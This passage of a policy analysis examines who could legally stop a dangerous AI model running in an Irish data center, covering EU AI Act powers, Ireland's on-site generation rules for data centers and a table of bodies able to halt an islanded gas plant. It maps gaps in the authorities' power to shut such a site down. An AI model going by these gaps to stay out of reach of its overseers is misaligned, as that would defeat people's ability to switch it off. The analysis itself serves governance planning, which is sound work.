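The Commission would have a better argument if the company had already released the model in Europe. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. The Commission could evaluate the model, find a serious and substantiated concern, and request under Article 93 that the company stop running it internally until it had fixed the problem. No court has ruled on whether Article 93 allows such a request. Even if it does, the Commission could do no more than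 fine a company that refused, and would need a national authority with some other power to stop the turbines.

### Ireland's conditions for new data centers

Data centers used 22 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. In response, the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, issued a policy in December 2025 that requires new data centers seeking a grid connection to provide generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match the capacity they request. The generators or batteries must take part in the wholesale electricity market, so the grid operator, EirGrid, can call on them. Each data center must also eventually meet at least 80 percent of its annual demand with additional renewable electricity from Ireland.

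The policy protects the grid, but it can make a data center harder to turn off. If a site requests 100 megawatts and builds a gas plant of the same size that can run without the grid, disconnecting the site in a shortage will not stop the computers. A site that met the requirement with batteries would run for only a few hours after disconnection. A site that relied on a nearby plant connected to it only through the public grid would lose that power as soon as EirGrid disconnected it.

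The Irish government has discouraged developers from leaving the grid altogether. Its July 2022 statement on data centers, which is guidance and not a ban, said that islanded sites running mainly on fossil fuels would not be in line with national policy. Gas Networks Ireland, the state-owned company that runs the pipelines, generally has to offer a connection to any applicant that meets the terms the regulator has approved. The regulator could tighten those terms for future sites, but existing customers would keep their connections.

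### Who could stop an Irish data center's turbines

The 100-megawatt gas plant would burn about 264 megawatts of fuel, more than five times the threshold in the Industrial Emissions Directive. It would therefore need a license from Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency. Several bodies could act against it, on different grounds:

| Who could act | Main ground | Effect if the plant is islanded |
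|---|---|---|
| EirGrid | Protecting the grid | None |
| Gas Networks Ireland | A gas emergency or unsafe equipment | Stops the plant unless it has stored fuel |
| Environmental Protection Agency | A license breach that poses immediate danger | Stops the plant until it complies |
| Utilities regulator | Breach of a generating license | Can lead to an order to comply |
| Energy minister | A fuel shortage that requires state control | Can cut off the plant's fuel |
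| High Court | Lack of a license or planning permission, or a nuisance | Stops the plant for as long as the court orders |

Gas Networks Ireland could probably act fastest, because it manages national gas emergencies and can tell large users to stop taking gas. But Irish policy requires gas-fired power stations to keep several days of backup fuel. If that duty applied to the data center's plant, cutting off the gas would not stop the turbines until the backup fuel ran out.

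Ireland's nearest equivalent to Britain's Energy Act is the Fuels (Control of Supplies) Act 1971. The minister can use its powers only after the government declares that the common good requires the state to control fuel supplies. The Act mainly covers the supply and distribution of fuel, and it gives the minister no clear authority to order a named generator to stop.

In 2025 the Irish High Court ordered one turbine at a wind farm in County Wexford to shut down permanently, after finding that its noise was a nuisance to people living nearby. The case took years, and the owner lost only part of the wind farm's output. A data center that depended on all its turbines would ask the court for a milder remedy, such as soundproofing or limits on night-time use.

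None of these bodies could act merely because the AI system was dangerous. Ireland also has no counterpart to Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, and its constitution allows emergency laws to override constitutional rights only in time of war or armed rebellion. The government would probably have to ask parliament for an ordinary law to close the data center. Parliament can act quickly, as it did in February 2013 when it passed a law overnight to liquidate a state-owned bank. The data center's owner could then argue in court that the law was an unjust attack on its property rights.
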